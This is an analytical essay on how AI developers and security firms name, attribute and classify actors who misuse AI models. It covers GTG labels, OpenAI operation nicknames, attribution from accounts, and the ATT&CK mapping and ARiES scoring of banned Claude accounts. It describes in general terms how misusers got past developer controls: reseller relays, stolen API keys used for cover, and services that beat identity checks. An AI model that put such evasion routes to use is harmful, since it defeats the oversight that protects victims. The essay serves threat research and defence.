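The meanings of 5 and 8 are also unclear. The French agency and the Istanbul company that sold covert influence are GTG-54002 and GTG-84005, so neither digit can be a code for commercial sellers. The 8 might stand for the Middle East outside Iran and the 5 for everywhere else. But a surveillance vendor that Anthropic describes as apparently Israeli-Singaporean is GTG-54009, which fits this explanation only if Anthropic gave more weight to the vendor's link to Singapore than to its link to Israel.

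The second digit matches the harm area for 35 of the 39 labels, if 4 covers both influence and surveillance. The exceptions are GTG-30004, GTG-30005, GTG-30006 and GTG-50027, which are in the surveillance section but have a 0, like the cyber cases. The first three are Iranian actors who wrote malware or researched software weaknesses, which could explain the 0. But GTG-34007, another Iranian case in the same section, involved a malicious browser extension and has a 4. GTG-50027 is the consultant in Mali, whose platform intercepted communications across the country's mobile networks.

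Six labels end in 001, so the last three digits are probably a serial number that restarts for each combination of the first two digits. Readers therefore can't work out the total number of GTGs from the highest number in the report.

Anthropic's earlier labels had four digits. In November 2025 it described a Chinese state-sponsored group as GTG-1002, and the September 2026 report refers to GTG-10002 "as previously reported". The company seems to have inserted a 0 as the second digit, where the other cyber cases also have a 0, which supports the inference about harm areas. Anthropic's August 2025 report used GTG-2002 for a criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations. A simulated version of that actor's instructions to Claude includes a request to communicate in Russian. If 2 already meant Russia, it is unclear why the label for the Russian-speaking extortionist of 2026 begins with a 5,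 unless Anthropic knew more about where the earlier actor was based.

Anyone who uses the digits to count Russian operations would miss GTG-04001. Building an attribution into a name also causes problems if the attribution changes. The company must then either keep a misleading label or issue a new one, which makes the actor harder to follow from report to report. MITRE's group numbers avoid this because they encode nothing. If the first digit does indicate origin, giving its biological cases GTG numbers would also have revealed the countries Anthropic chose to withhold.

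### OpenAI's headings and nicknames

In its first threat report, published alongside one from Microsoft in February 2024, OpenAI used Microsoft's names, such as Forest Blizzard and Charcoal Typhoon, for the five state-affiliated groups it had banned. Since then it has mostly named operations itself.

Most headings on the contents page of OpenAI's February 2026 report give a type of activity and then a nickname. "Scam" covers Operation "Date Bait" and Operation "False Witness", "Virtual targeting" covers Operation "Silver Lining Playbook", and "Covert IO" (influence operation) covers "Trolling Stone", "No Bell" and "Fish Food". The last heading, also under "Covert IO", is China's "Cyber Special Operations", which instead combines a country with the operators' own term for their work.

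Naming operations makes sense because an operation can extend well beyond the accounts that OpenAI bans. OpenAI notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that an operator may use different AI models at different stages of the work. The nicknames are also easy to remember and don't imply who was responsible, so OpenAI can revise an attribution without changing the name.

However, readers cannot sort the nicknames or tell from them whether the same people ran two operations. It is also unclear how long a nickname is meant to last. OpenAI returned to "A2Z" and "Stop News" after first reporting them, so those two work as names for threat groups, but others may only ever be titles for a single case study. OpenAI's headings lack ATT&CK's separate entries for groups and campaigns, which let an actor's second campaign have its own name and stay linked to the first.

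OpenAI usually hedges when it describes an actor's origin. In its June 2025 report, it judged that four of the ten cases "likely had a Chinese origin". It described comment spamming as "apparently from the Philippines" and some covert influence attempts as "potentially linked with Russia and Iran". In October 2025, OpenAI reported a "likely Russia-origin" influence operation, a crime network "apparently located in Cambodia" and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts.

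"Potentially linked" presumably expresses less confidence than "likely", but it's hard to know how much less, or where "apparently" falls between them. The phrases also make different claims, because an operation's origin, its operators' location, its link to a country and the language of an account can all point to different places. For example, people from another country may run a scam compound in Cambodia. Sometimes the hedge is about the type of activity rather than its origin. The June report mentions "a likely task scam from Cambodia", where "likely" expresses doubt about whether it was a task scam.

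### Google's and Microsoft's existing groups

Google Threat Intelligence Group published reports on AI misuse in February, May, September and November 2026. Their titles are about what attackers do with AI. For example, the February title includes "Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration", and the September title includes "From Prompting to Autonomy".

The actors in these reports often have names from Google's wider work on hacking. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group linked UNC2814 to AI use. UNC is short for "uncategorised", a prefix from Mandiant, the security firm Google bought in 2022. Analysts use it for a cluster of activity they can follow before settling who is responsible. If they learn enough, they may move the cluster into a group with an APT number, which usually means state-backed espionage, or a FIN number, which means the group is after money. Townsend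 (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, mentions two more examples from the September report: UNC6780, also called TeamPCP, and UNC6508, which has a "PRC-nexus", or connection to China.

Google can do this because it has several sources of information about attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May report on Mandiant's breach investigations, activity in Gemini and its own research. Google may already have described a group's malware and victims, and can then add the group's use of AI. The reports also cover other companies' AI tools, so a group can appear in them without ever having had a Gemini account.

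A UNC number does not indicate an actor's type or country, so Google adds these in words. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes some actors as "associated with" China or North Korea and others as "suspected Russia-nexus". These are graded judgements, much like OpenAI's, and readers again have to guess how the grades compare.

Since 2023, Microsoft has named groups after weather, with a family name for each origin or type: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, Tempest for financially motivated groups, Tsunami for companies that sell hacking tools and services, and Flood for influence operations. It labels a new cluster "Storm" plus a number until it is highly confident about the cluster's origin or the actor's identity. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft publishes what its names mean, so a reader who sees "Blizzard" knows that the company is attributing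 the group to Russia.

The weather names still combine two kinds of information, since some families represent countries and others represent types of actor. A criminal group in Russia is a Tempest, not a Blizzard, so its name doesn't identify its country. Microsoft also names things other than groups. According to Anthropic, a Microsoft report in July 2026 gave the name CaptiveCrunch to a method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 used through hotel Wi-Fi.

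Google's and Microsoft's approach works best for actors who already have a record of hacking. The Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts would probably not have appeared in a catalogue of network intruders. Anthropic's and OpenAI's labels can easily cover such a person, but a new label comes with no history of the actor.

### The four systems compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
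|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a name | An actor, sometimes covering several operations | Usually an operation | A group or cluster, often one Google already tracks | A group or cluster that Microsoft tracks |
| Form of the name | GTG and a number | A nickname | UNC, APT or FIN and a number | A weather name, or "Storm" and a number |
| Example | GTG-20006 | "Fish Food" | UNC2814 | Midnight Blizzard |
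| Origin or type in the name | Apparently, but with no published key | Usually neither | Type for APT and FIN, neither for UNC | One or the other, with a published key |
| How it describes actors | Varying phrases, such as "state-aligned" or "financially motivated" | Mostly by probable origin | By connection to a state, or as criminal or private-sector | By family name, such as Typhoon or Tempest |
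| Main headings | Seven harm areas (September 2026) | Types of activity (February 2026) | Ways of using AI, judging by the 2026 titles | Tracked groups (February 2024) |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high for some claims, with looser wording elsewhere | Words such as "likely" and "apparently" | Words such as "suspected" | "Storm" until confidence is high |

### Where the categories overlap

AI companies share some descriptions of actors, most commonly a link to a state, but their wording varies. A single Anthropic report uses "state-nexus", "state-aligned", "state-directed" and "suspected state-sponsored". "State-directed" suggests that someone in government gave orders, while "state-aligned" might mean only that the actor's work suited the government. OpenAI's "Russia-origin" doesn't necessarily imply state involvement. Treating all these phrases as the STIX type "nation-state" would turn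 several cautious statements into a firm one.

Financial motive is also a common label. Anthropic uses it as a type of actor, Microsoft as a family of names and Google as a prefix. OpenAI's nearest heading is "Scam", which describes an activity and does not cover every actor who wants money. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money but got it through break-ins and extortion, so they would not belong under "Scam". The French agency presumably wanted money too, but its work would go under "Covert IO".

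Similar labels for commercial actors can have different meanings. Microsoft's Tsunami family and the new "private-sector" type in STIX cover businesses that sell the means of attack. Google (2026) uses "private sector entities" for companies that try to extract the abilities of its models, a practice it calls a form of corporate espionage. These companies would fit better under "competitor" in STIX. Software that matched the two phrases would put a spyware seller and a rival AI lab in the same category.

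The label "hacktivist" combines a motive with a method. Anthropic uses it for GTG-50029, a French-speaking individual who broke into the systems of European political parties and media. It does not fit the Bangladeshi propagandist, who also worked for a political cause but did no hacking. A vocabulary with separate terms for motive and method could show that both actors had political motives.

Distillation is the clearest case of one company reporting an activity where another lists an actor. Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen frequent attempts at model extraction but no direct attacks on its AI products by advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced hacking groups that often work for states. It described extraction as an activity of companies it did not name. Anthropic made distillation a harm area and gave seven Chinese labs their own GTG numbers, in the same series it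 uses for spies and extortionists. A combined list of threat groups would therefore include DeepSeek, as GTG-16001, but not the companies that Google caught doing something similar.

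## Can a developer tell what type of actor is behind an account?

To assign a label such as "hacktivist" or "state-directed", an analyst decides which accounts belong together, works out who uses them, and then judges what type of actor those people are. An AI developer can often do the first step with its own records, but usually needs outside evidence for the second. The third may depend on people who never used the account, such as a client or a commanding officer.

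### From accounts to a cluster

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, publishes its rules for these steps. It normally opens a cluster only after seeing at least two related events, and its analysts must write down why they think the link is more than coincidence. Events can be related because they share an indicator, involve similar methods, hit the same kind of victim or happen close together.

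A developer can group accounts in much the same way. Anthropic connected a second set of accounts to GTG-14022, the operation that monitored Chinese dissidents, through shared infrastructure. The accounts behind a campaign for the exiled Iranian opposition shared no infrastructure, but the investigators found the same playbook in every workspace.

Anthropic used the label GTG-14021 for three cases of surveillance by people linked to Chinese police and security bodies. The people in two of the cases used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but this link is weaker than it looks because any other subscriber could have used it too. A stronger link is that the work in all three cases served the same policy of suppressing unrest.

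Shared tools are also becoming weaker evidence of a connection between attackers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist, and GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, both used publicly available AI agent frameworks, but Anthropic found no connection between them. Unit 42 treats similar code as a possible sign of a common developer, but that developer may now be a third party whose software both attackers downloaded.

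Resellers are a more serious problem because they pass many people's requests through accounts the reseller controls. Chinese developers call these services "transfer stations". Tom's Hardware reports that they operate openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao and keep their prices low partly by using stolen credentials.

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account served as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. An analyst who assumed the account belonged to one person would have attributed all the customers' work to a single virologist. Classifying each customer's session is more useful here than classifying the whole account, but analysts have to judge which messages belong to which session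 because all the customers share the same account details.

Relays can also make rival organisations look like a single actor. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used for distillation also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The person sending the prompts may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had forwarded its customers' requests to Claude while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera data about a single person. An analyst could correctly infer from those prompts that the user was military and still be wrong to list the Chinese military among the groups that sought out Claude.

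The hacktivist GTG-50029 worked through stolen API keys, so one person's activity was spread across other people's accounts, whereas the relay put many users behind one account. A count based on accounts would have listed the keys' owners, who were victims, as attackers. Anthropic calls this benefit of stolen keys "cover", and notes that thieves can also resell the keys or run their work at the owner's expense. To find such an actor, a developer has to notice that part of a customer's traffic doesn't fit the rest.

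Stricter identity checks are of limited help. Zilan Qian, writing for ChinaTalk, found that each new control, from location blocks to live face checks, led to a new service for getting around it. A verified identity may therefore belong to someone other than the user.

### From a cluster to an actor

*Counter Threat Unit Researchers Publish Threat Group Definitions*, from the security firm Secureworks, explains that clusters and actors do not always match one to one. A subcontractor may take on a new contract, and an intelligence service may run several teams whose targets and methods look unrelated. Secureworks finds clusters much easier to establish than actors, whom analysts can rarely identify unless the actors make gross mistakes or a government provides evidence.

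Unit 42 has an intermediate level, the temporary threat group, for activity that its analysts confidently attribute to a single actor they cannot yet name. They normally watch the activity for at least six months first. They also map it to the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. A permanent name requires several pieces of evidence under each of these four headings.

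An AI developer would struggle to meet this standard. It bans accounts when it finds abuse, which can end the observation long before six months have passed, and it often sees little of the victims or the attack infrastructure. But Unit 42 allows a faster decision when the data are unusually rich, and a long record of someone planning an operation might qualify. Observation may also continue after a ban. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of Anthropic's first round of bans.

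Users' own statements are the most tempting evidence of who they are, but they need careful handling. Unit 42 scores each piece of evidence using the Admiralty System, which rates the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. Separate ratings suit prompts well because a developer's logs are highly reliable evidence of what someone typed, even when what they typed is false.

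In two of Anthropic's weapons cases, users made doubtful or misleading claims about themselves. The freelance team in Russia that worked on drone software claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The user behind GTG-17001, who worked on an anti-torpedo system, posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but could not tell which one.

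Outside sources can raise the credibility score. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

### From an actor to a type

Even a well-documented actor can be hard to classify, especially when a government buys work from private companies. GTG-14010 tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur armed units there. The user looked for targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, and using those relatives to pressure them would require help from China's domestic security services. The user also drafted bids and brochures for selling surveillance systems to government offices, as a contractor would. Anthropic has low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it.

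Anthropic has medium confidence that GTG-14022 was also a contractor. The actor produced daily briefings for officials, some of which recommended measures that only a state could carry out. The briefings show who they were meant for, but either a civil servant or a hired analyst could have written them. Anthropic does not explain why it is more confident in this case than in the Syrian one.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with two Chinese influence campaigns. For "Data Center Bandwagon", it went further than naming a probable country of origin and judged that the operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. For "Tech and Tariffs", the prompts were full of public security terms, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. Police vocabulary is good evidence of what someone works on, but weaker evidence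 of who employs them.

### Is skill still evidence of a state?

Security researchers have long associated complex operations with states and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now argues that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI supplies labour and tools that only well-resourced teams used to have. The company cites a hacktivist, a loose set of criminals and a Russian espionage actor, who all ran campaigns against many victims in similar ways.

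The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates at a school of computing and communication. They set up AI agents that looked for software weaknesses around the clock, even while the operators were away. The agents' work on a major security product led to the discovery of several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the operators confirmed in their own lab. Another workflow found more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in network appliances in one month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries.

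The case is weaker evidence of unskilled people doing skilled work than it first appears. Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students, so CyberScoop's phrase "run by Chinese undergraduates" is a slight overstatement. One of the two had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Students can be very good hackers, and designing a system of agents takes skill too. The case does undermine the assumption that this much output requires a large staff.

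It is unclear what type of actor was behind GTG-10007. Anthropic calls it an espionage operation, and the material it collected matched the interests of state intelligence. But the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence team, and Anthropic names no sponsor. The operators could have been contractors, recruits in training or ambitious students building a portfolio.

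GTG-10007's rating on the STIX sophistication scale depends on whether the analyst rates the people or the results. The STIX Project's first-generation vocabulary, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, combined the two. It defined "innovators" as having deep knowledge of networks, operating systems and firmware, and as being largely responsible for discovering unknown vulnerabilities. GTG-10007 discovered unknown vulnerabilities, but an outsider can't tell how much its operators knew.

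Other cases have a similar gap. Anthropic notes that people who direct AI in break-ins like those by the ShinyHunters affiliates may often not understand the systems they enter. OpenAI described users, probably in China, who drafted emails from a consulting firm to US officials and analysts. The style of the emails resembled an approach by a foreign intelligence service, but one of the users claimed to be a novice programmer and asked for non-technical instructions for installing face-swapping software. Neither company has rated these cases on the STIX scale, so the levels in the table come from applying the scale's definitions to the published details.

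| Case | Evidence about the people | What the operation did | Level for the people | Level for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Two computing students, one with industry experience | Found unknown vulnerabilities and built working exploits | Perhaps intermediate or advanced | Expert or innovator |
| GTG-50029 | One hacktivist, whose skill without AI is unclear | Exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw on at least four sites | Unclear | Expert or innovator |
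| ShinyHunters affiliates | May not understand the systems they enter | In one case, took over 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours | Perhaps minimal or intermediate | Advanced |
| "Silver Lining Playbook" (the consulting firm) | One self-described novice programmer | Wrote tailored emails to officials and analysts | None or minimal | Not applicable, since there was no intrusion |

The last row shows another limit of the scale, which rates technical attacks but not persuasion. The row also suggests that technical inexperience does not rule out a state actor.

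Skill should therefore have two fields, one for what the people can do themselves and one for what the operation achieved. A developer is well placed to fill in both, because it may see whether a user corrects the model's code or pastes in each error message and asks for a fix. Rating an operation in STIX would require an extension to the campaign object.

The difference between the two ratings would give a rough estimate of uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. The estimate would be rough because experts also delegate easy work, and a novice may have skilled colleagues who never use the account. When there is little evidence about the person, an analyst should rate only the operation.

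Anthropic's claim about sophistication goes further than its cases support. For GTG-17003, a Chinese user who researched American microwave weapons, Anthropic inferred "state-grade tradecraft" partly from how sophisticated the research was. The company also chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often a skilled operation now comes from one person. Complexity alone has become weak evidence of an actor's type, but particular habits can still help. Unit 42, for example, looks for repeated typing errors and developers' nicknames left in files.

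### What prompts reveal about purpose

Anthropic thinks intent now separates state hackers from criminals better than skill does. This helps AI developers, who often have better evidence of intent than of anything else. A breach investigator usually has to infer an attacker's purpose from the choice of victims and the stolen data, while a developer may have the assignment itself and the template for the final report.

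For instance, a local Chinese state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents in a government format. It then had the workflow written up as a manual for using AI, which an outside hacker would be unlikely to need. A user in a separate operation against religious groups disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Another actor gave Claude standing instructions for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, naming senior United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials as the intended readers of the work. Anthropic linked that operation to UAE government officials with high confidence, although its operators had designed it to be untraceable.

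Language can also contradict a cover story. The consulting firm in "Silver Lining Playbook" was supposedly based in Hong Kong, where people usually write in traditional Chinese characters. Its users wrote prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI inferred from this that they were on the mainland.

Some parts of a prompt are weak evidence about the user on their own. The GTG-14022 actor told Claude to play a senior analyst serving the Chinese government, but anyone can type such an instruction. It is informative only alongside other evidence, such as months of official briefings or a client's name. A user who knows that developers publish their findings could also plant false clues. Unit 42 checks for false clues when it examines an attacker's choice of victims, and developers should do the same with prompts.

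Purpose is hardest to judge when the same work can help or harm. The orthopoxvirus grant application proposed studying how the virus disables the immune system. The findings could help someone weaken a virus or preserve its ability to cause disease, and the application's stated goal was to weaken the virus.

Even a developer that knew everything about a user's intentions might not be able to tell what type of actor is behind the account. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists on work that ultimately served biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so an investigator could not have learned the programme's purpose from an honest account of their aims.

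### Separate fields for type, sponsor and confidence

Biopreparat is an extreme case of a common problem: the user and the organisation behind them can differ in both type and purpose. A contractor, for example, is a business, but its client may be a government. STIX's "nation-state" type would fit GTG-14010 whether the user was a contractor or a state employee, so it doesn't record the distinction Anthropic was unsure about.

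A single confidence level would make the record more misleading. The company has low confidence only about whether GTG-14010 is a contractor or a state body, and it describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without that qualification. A record with the entries "nation-state" and "low confidence" would wrongly suggest that the state connection was the doubtful part. The record should give the operator's type, the sponsor and the confidence in each.

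STIX can already do part of this, with separate objects for the contractor and the client and a confidence level on the link between them. The link can also have start and end dates (OASIS Open, 2025), which helps when a contractor changes clients. Recording the operator's type is more awkward, because a threat actor object has one confidence value for everything in it. A developer that was sure of an actor's motive but unsure of its type would have to explain the difference in the free-text description or add a custom field.

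Each field also needs "unknown" as an allowed value. Unit 42 includes a tag in each cluster's name to show whether the motivation is state-backed, criminal, mixed or unknown. In its worked example, an adversary with an unclear motive attacks American medical facilities, and Unit 42 names the cluster CL-UNK-0042. Analysts later find that the attackers share infrastructure and custom malware with a state-backed cluster, so they merge the two into a temporary group tagged as state-backed. If they had been forced to choose at the start, they might well have picked "criminal", since hospitals are common targets for extortion.

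An empty field is a poor substitute for "unknown", because it could also mean that nobody looked. "Unknown" should also be distinct from "none". Anthropic found no proof that Bangladesh's Awami League had directed or funded the operator who promoted the party with false news, but the operator may still have had a sponsor.

The record for the orthopoxvirus case would need one entry for the relay's operator and another for the customer, whose type would be marked "unknown".

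Analysts may label difficult cases "unknown" and never return to them. Unit 42 reduces this risk by requiring its analysts to determine a group's motivation before giving it a permanent name. OpenAI often names an operation when first reporting it, so it would need another reason to reopen the question, such as a fixed review date or a match with another company's case.

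## What happened when banned accounts were mapped onto MITRE's catalogue of techniques?

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes what attackers do, and AI developers can usually see that better than they can see who the attackers are. Guru and colleagues applied it to the 832 banned accounts in their June 2026 study. They recorded which ATT&CK techniques each user had sought Claude's help with, and gave each account a risk score. They found an entry for every step they counted, but argue that the catalogue has no term for an AI agent that links the steps together.

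### How the mapping worked

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics. MITRE says the current version, version 20, has 831 techniques and sub-techniques for corporate networks and mobile devices. If version 18 was about the same size, the users sought help with more than half of the catalogue.

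Accounts have an average of 16.7 observations each, and the median account has 16 different techniques. An observation therefore probably records one technique on one account, no matter how many times the user returned to it. If so, someone who asked once for a password stealer would count the same under that technique as someone who stole passwords from a hundred companies.

The broad coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts they knew enough about to map, so hard cases were less likely to be in the sample. They also report that all 13,873 observations fit ATT&CK, but they describe other behaviour that has no entry, so the count evidently excluded it. A better test would list everything a random sample of banned users did and measure how much of it ATT&CK could not describe.

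### What the users wanted

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Process injection (running malicious code inside a legitimate program) | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) | 6.5% |

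Most users wanted help with preparation, and far fewer used Claude once they were inside a victim's network. Moving laterally through the network, gaining higher privileges, taking data out and causing damage together made up 8.7% of observations. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, which manages user accounts in many corporate networks, were also rarer than their importance in real break-ins would suggest.

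Attackers may have preferred to do this work themselves, Claude may have refused such requests more often, or Anthropic may have banned many users before they got that far. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

In April 2026, five weeks before the study came out, MITRE split Defense Evasion, the study's largest category, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anyone who repeats the study with a newer version of the catalogue will have to re-sort the old observations before comparing the results.

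### Requested and executed techniques

The percentages do not measure how often anyone used a technique against a victim. Guru and colleagues list 30.3% of accounts under process injection, for example, but say these users had AI write code that could be injected into legitimate processes. Some of that code may never have run.

Other observations come from real attacks. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecoms company Verizon, used 11 months of the same data. It explains that the mapping covers both users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had it carry out the technique as an agent. The published totals do not separate the two.

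The difference matters less for malware development, because writing the malware is itself the technique. But a single request can add other techniques that nobody has yet carried out. If a user asks for a program that hides its code, switches off antivirus software and copies files, an analyst could record three techniques besides malware development. This probably helps explain why the typical account has 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago such breadth might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. The comparison is doubtful, because a count from that time would mostly have come from investigations of actual intrusions.

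Specialists interpret the figures differently. Guru and colleagues think the 55.9% for local data collection shows that attackers want to harvest data from compromised systems. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, describe it as data from "the attacker's own systems". They work for Vectra, which sells tools for detecting intruders inside networks, and they argue that most of the observed AI use happens on machines that victims cannot monitor. That is probably right for writing malware, but ATT&CK's local data technique covers collecting data from a victim's machine, so the figure must include either actual thefts or code meant for theft.

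A record could avoid this confusion by stating how far each technique got. The levels below are one way to do it.

| Level | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A user asks for code that steals saved passwords | Whether the model provided it |
| Supplied | The model writes the code | Whether it works and whether anyone ran it |
| Executed | An agent runs the code and receives a result | Whether the machine was a victim's and the result was genuine |
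| Confirmed | The victim finds that someone stole the passwords | Possibly who did it |

An AI developer can often establish the first two levels from its own logs, and the third if the user worked through an agent. For the fourth, it will usually need information from the victim or a security firm. Without such a field, a group's ATT&CK profile could include methods the group only asked about, and defenders might spend time preparing for them.

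### What Verizon found in the data

Unlike Anthropic, Verizon had a collection of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the network-entry techniques that users sought AI help with, and exploiting software vulnerabilities made up 32%. Phishing was the way in for 16% of the actual breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon cautiously concluded that AI help may not be making phishing of organisations more successful.

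The summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, while Anthropic's accounts date from March 2025 to February 2026, so any effect of the later AI use would not show up in the breaches. Verizon also notes that its data exclude fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might help attackers more.

The share of breaches that involved exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31%, which worries Verizon because there is demand for AI help with exploiting them. Comparing the banned accounts with the breaches cannot show that AI caused the rise, since nothing links particular accounts to particular breaches.

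Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. It counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's software list already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, so defenders need to keep pace but not start again.

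This result has the same limitation as the coverage figures. Because Anthropic sorted everything into existing ATT&CK entries, the analysis could find rare techniques but not new ones, as Verizon acknowledges.

### The ARiES risk score

Guru and colleagues also created the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), because a list of techniques does not show which accounts deserve attention first. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components.

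| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, other intelligence about the user and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and the risk of the interface, with the API and coding agents scoring highest |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, according to safety classifiers and investigators |

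Security analysts normally use "vulnerability" for a weakness in the victim's systems, but in ARiES it means what the model can contribute. Another company that reused the three headings without the definitions could easily produce scores that look comparable but aren't.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases most need defenders' attention, so they added the components to keep a zero for one from canceling out the others.

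The following example is invented. The user of account A openly plans to attack a hospital and gets working malware from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but investigators find no sign that anyone has deployed it. The user of account B is a less capable criminal who gets modest help and does some damage.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (out of 35) | 28 | 14 |
| Vulnerability (out of 35) | 28 | 14 |
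| Impact (out of 30) | 0 | 12 |
| Total by addition | 56 | 40 |
| Total by multiplication, scaled to 100 | 0 | 6.4 |

The last row is the product of the three components, each taken as a fraction of its maximum. Account B has 0.4 for all three, so its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 out of 100. Multiplication ranks B first and gives A a risk score of zero, while addition ranks A first. In practice, A might get a few impact points for the harm the malware could do.

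Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, because the ARiES score is calculated by addition, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score can also be high for someone who means no harm, such as the inexperienced user in one of their scenarios who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Anthropic has good reason to look at that account, but its user would not be a threat actor in the usual sense, so a high score is not enough to identify a threat actor.

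Totals fall into low, medium, high and critical tiers, but Guru and colleagues don't give the cut-offs. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of its 793 accounts, or at most seven, were in the high and critical tiers.

### Do skill and breadth predict risk?

Guru and colleagues found that an account's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of its risk score. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) They removed skill from the score first to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Squaring these correlations shows that skill and the number of techniques each account for only 7 or 8% of the variation in the scores.

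The number of techniques users sought help with also varied little with skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The weak link between skill and risk may partly reflect how Anthropic measured skill. Claude graded it from the user's prompts and tools. The grade combined the user's own ability with the expertise the work required, although the two can differ widely. Errors in the grades would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a great deal. The correlation could also be weaker because the sample includes only people whose misuse was serious and detailed enough to map.

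Lateral movement was the best marker of risk that Guru and colleagues found. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The link is plausible, but the scoring method may partly explain it. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest "risk weight", and investigators would naturally give more impact points to someone working inside a victim's network.

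They also report that several techniques, including stealing stored passwords and using remote login services, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole sample. They do not define that group. If it contains only the high and critical tiers, the comparison depends on a handful of accounts.

Guru and colleagues conclude that skill and breadth are poor predictors of uplift. ARiES does not measure uplift directly, because it doesn't estimate what the actor could have done without AI. An expert team could get a very high score for an attack it could have carried out unaided.

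### Did the risk increase?

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but users moved somewhat towards work inside networks. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of malware and other attack capabilities fell by 12%.

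Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but other changes could have produced some of this rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The interface also affects the score, so a move from the chat window to Claude Code would have raised it even if users' aims had stayed the same. Claude Code was involved in 80% of cases over the year, but Guru and colleagues do not say how that share changed between the two halves. And if many accounts were just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small rise in scores would have moved many of them above it.

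They also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. The published figures do not establish this, because they are shares of a selected sample rather than counts of everyone Anthropic caught.

Later comparisons will be harder still, because Anthropic is expanding its detection of techniques associated with high ARiES scores.

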